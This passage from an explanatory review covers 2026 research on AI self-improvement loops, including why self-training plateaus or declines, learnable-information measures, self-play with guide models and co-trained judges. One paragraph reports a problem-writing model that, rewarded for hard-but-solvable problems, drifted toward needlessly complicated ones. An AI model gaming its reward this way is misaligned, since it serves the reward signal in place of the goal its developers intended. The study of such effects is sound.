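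The figures in the table follow an odd pattern, though. Those for induction are all close to either 76 or 460, and the other two columns also jump between low and high levels. The method may be partly responsible, because it takes the estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the smallest total of model bits and remaining loss. A tiny change in the totals can therefore shift the estimate to a different pass. Epiplexity itself has this weakness when two models have nearly equal totals. Liu and colleagues caution that the measure is recent and not yet widely validated, and that learnable structure is not always useful for a task.

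They propose three conditions for a loop that keeps improving:

1. Setting and checking tasks is easier than solving them, and each improvement in the solver also improves the task-setter and the checker.
2. The model's size or its thinking time grows as the tasks get richer.
3. The loop looks for new outside material to build tasks from.

These conditions are proposals, since neither experiment ran a loop that met all three. The first condition also has limits, as Liu and colleagues recognize. If solving a problem is far harder than setting it, as with factoring the product of two large primes, the solutions look random to the solver and it learns nothing from them.

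### Why do loops stop improving?

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a decline. They ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds, each starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In every run, accuracy on mathematics problems rose, levelled off and then fell. The best versions from each run averaged 47.2%, and the last versions averaged 39.0%. The simplest loop peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%.

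Wang and colleagues also tracked what they call learnable information gain. A small separate model trains on the questions and answers from one round. The gain is how much worse it predicts the next round's text than the text it trained on. If the small model fits perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, so it is a useful signal for when to stop. Despite its name, it measures novelty rather than epiplexity, so a round of random letters would score high even though it would contain nothing to learn.

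Accuracy fell in the simplest loop even though the loop had an outside signal, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched the known right answer. The outside-signal inequality allows this, because it limits only how much a model can gain. The loop lost variety, with the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at a problem falling from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 by round 15. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt in eight fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. This happened partly because the training method left out the model's less likely answers when drawing samples, so each round reinforced the answers that were already likely.

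Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", and they take this as a sign that today's systems are below a fundamental threshold. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. More importantly, a plateau in one method doesn't establish a limit for every method. A loop may stall because of its training method, its computing budget or the information available to it. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one of the three and seeing whether the plateau moves.

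*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes earlier plateaus in self-play to the model that writes the practice problems. That model was rewarded for problems that the solver found hard but not impossible, and over time it produced needlessly complicated ones. Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a model that scores each problem for clarity and relevance. Without the guide, more than 80% of the practice problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B". When the guide was used, a 7-billion-parameter prover kept improving for 200 rounds on a set of 3,323 Lean problems. It solved more of them than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

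The researchers gave the loop some help by reading generated problems during a long test run and adjusting the guide's instructions. The result counts every target problem the loop solved at any point in training, so it reflects a long search as well as a better prover.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, instead trained the judge alongside the solver. Their loop covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where a judge model scores the answers because no checker exists. Progress stopped after about three rounds with a fixed judge but continued through all ten rounds when the judge was also trained. The final scores were 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones.

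The judge learned to prefer answers that should be better because of how the loop had made them, for instance by splitting a task into parts and solving each part separately. It did not learn from its own scores, so training it does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' advice to keep the judge stable. The assumption that these answers were better was wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the split-up answers better in only 21% of comparisons in round 1, but in 70% to 80% in later rounds. Making such answers takes extra computation but no outside information. The judge, however, brought in outside information because it started as an existing model trained on preference data, although Chu and colleagues describe the loop as using "zero data".

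The point at which a loop stalls also varies with the experiment. R-Zero, a loop that relies on voting, peaked in round 2 for Chu and colleagues and in round 9 for Wang and colleagues. Both groups started with the same model but used different tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, highlights a study in which self-play normally collapsed if either the selection of training data or the link between the reward and reality failed.

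Running a loop for longer has helped less. *StudyBench* (2026) followed five loops that all started from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and used between 8 and 614 GPU hours. All five flattened out or declined, and the loop that used the most GPU hours did not reach the highest plateau. A lack of running time therefore did not hold these loops back, but the size of the model may have. *StudyBench* did not vary the size, and models with 8 billion parameters are far smaller than the leading ones.

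More material has raised some plateaus slightly. In *SWE-growth* (2026), one model inserts bugs into software and another learns to fix them. The table gives percentage scores on a software repair test and on a test in a different setting, the command-line terminal.

| Starting tasks | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0 | 17.5 |
| 400 | 32.6 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 16.1 |

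Larger sets also kept the loop improving for more rounds, but the benefit did not reliably carry over to the terminal. When Wang and colleagues added outside mathematics problems after their own improved loop had stalled, the average score on seven tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. They took only the questions from outside, and the model worked out the solutions itself.

In mathematics, the question and the axioms already determine the answer, so a loop cannot stall for lack of information about it. Outside questions can still help, because a model can learn from them which problems people consider worth solving. Open-ended tasks are different, since no amount of computation on the rules of grammar will reveal which of two stories readers prefer. A loop that improves at writing stories may therefore run out of information about its readers before it runs out of computing time.
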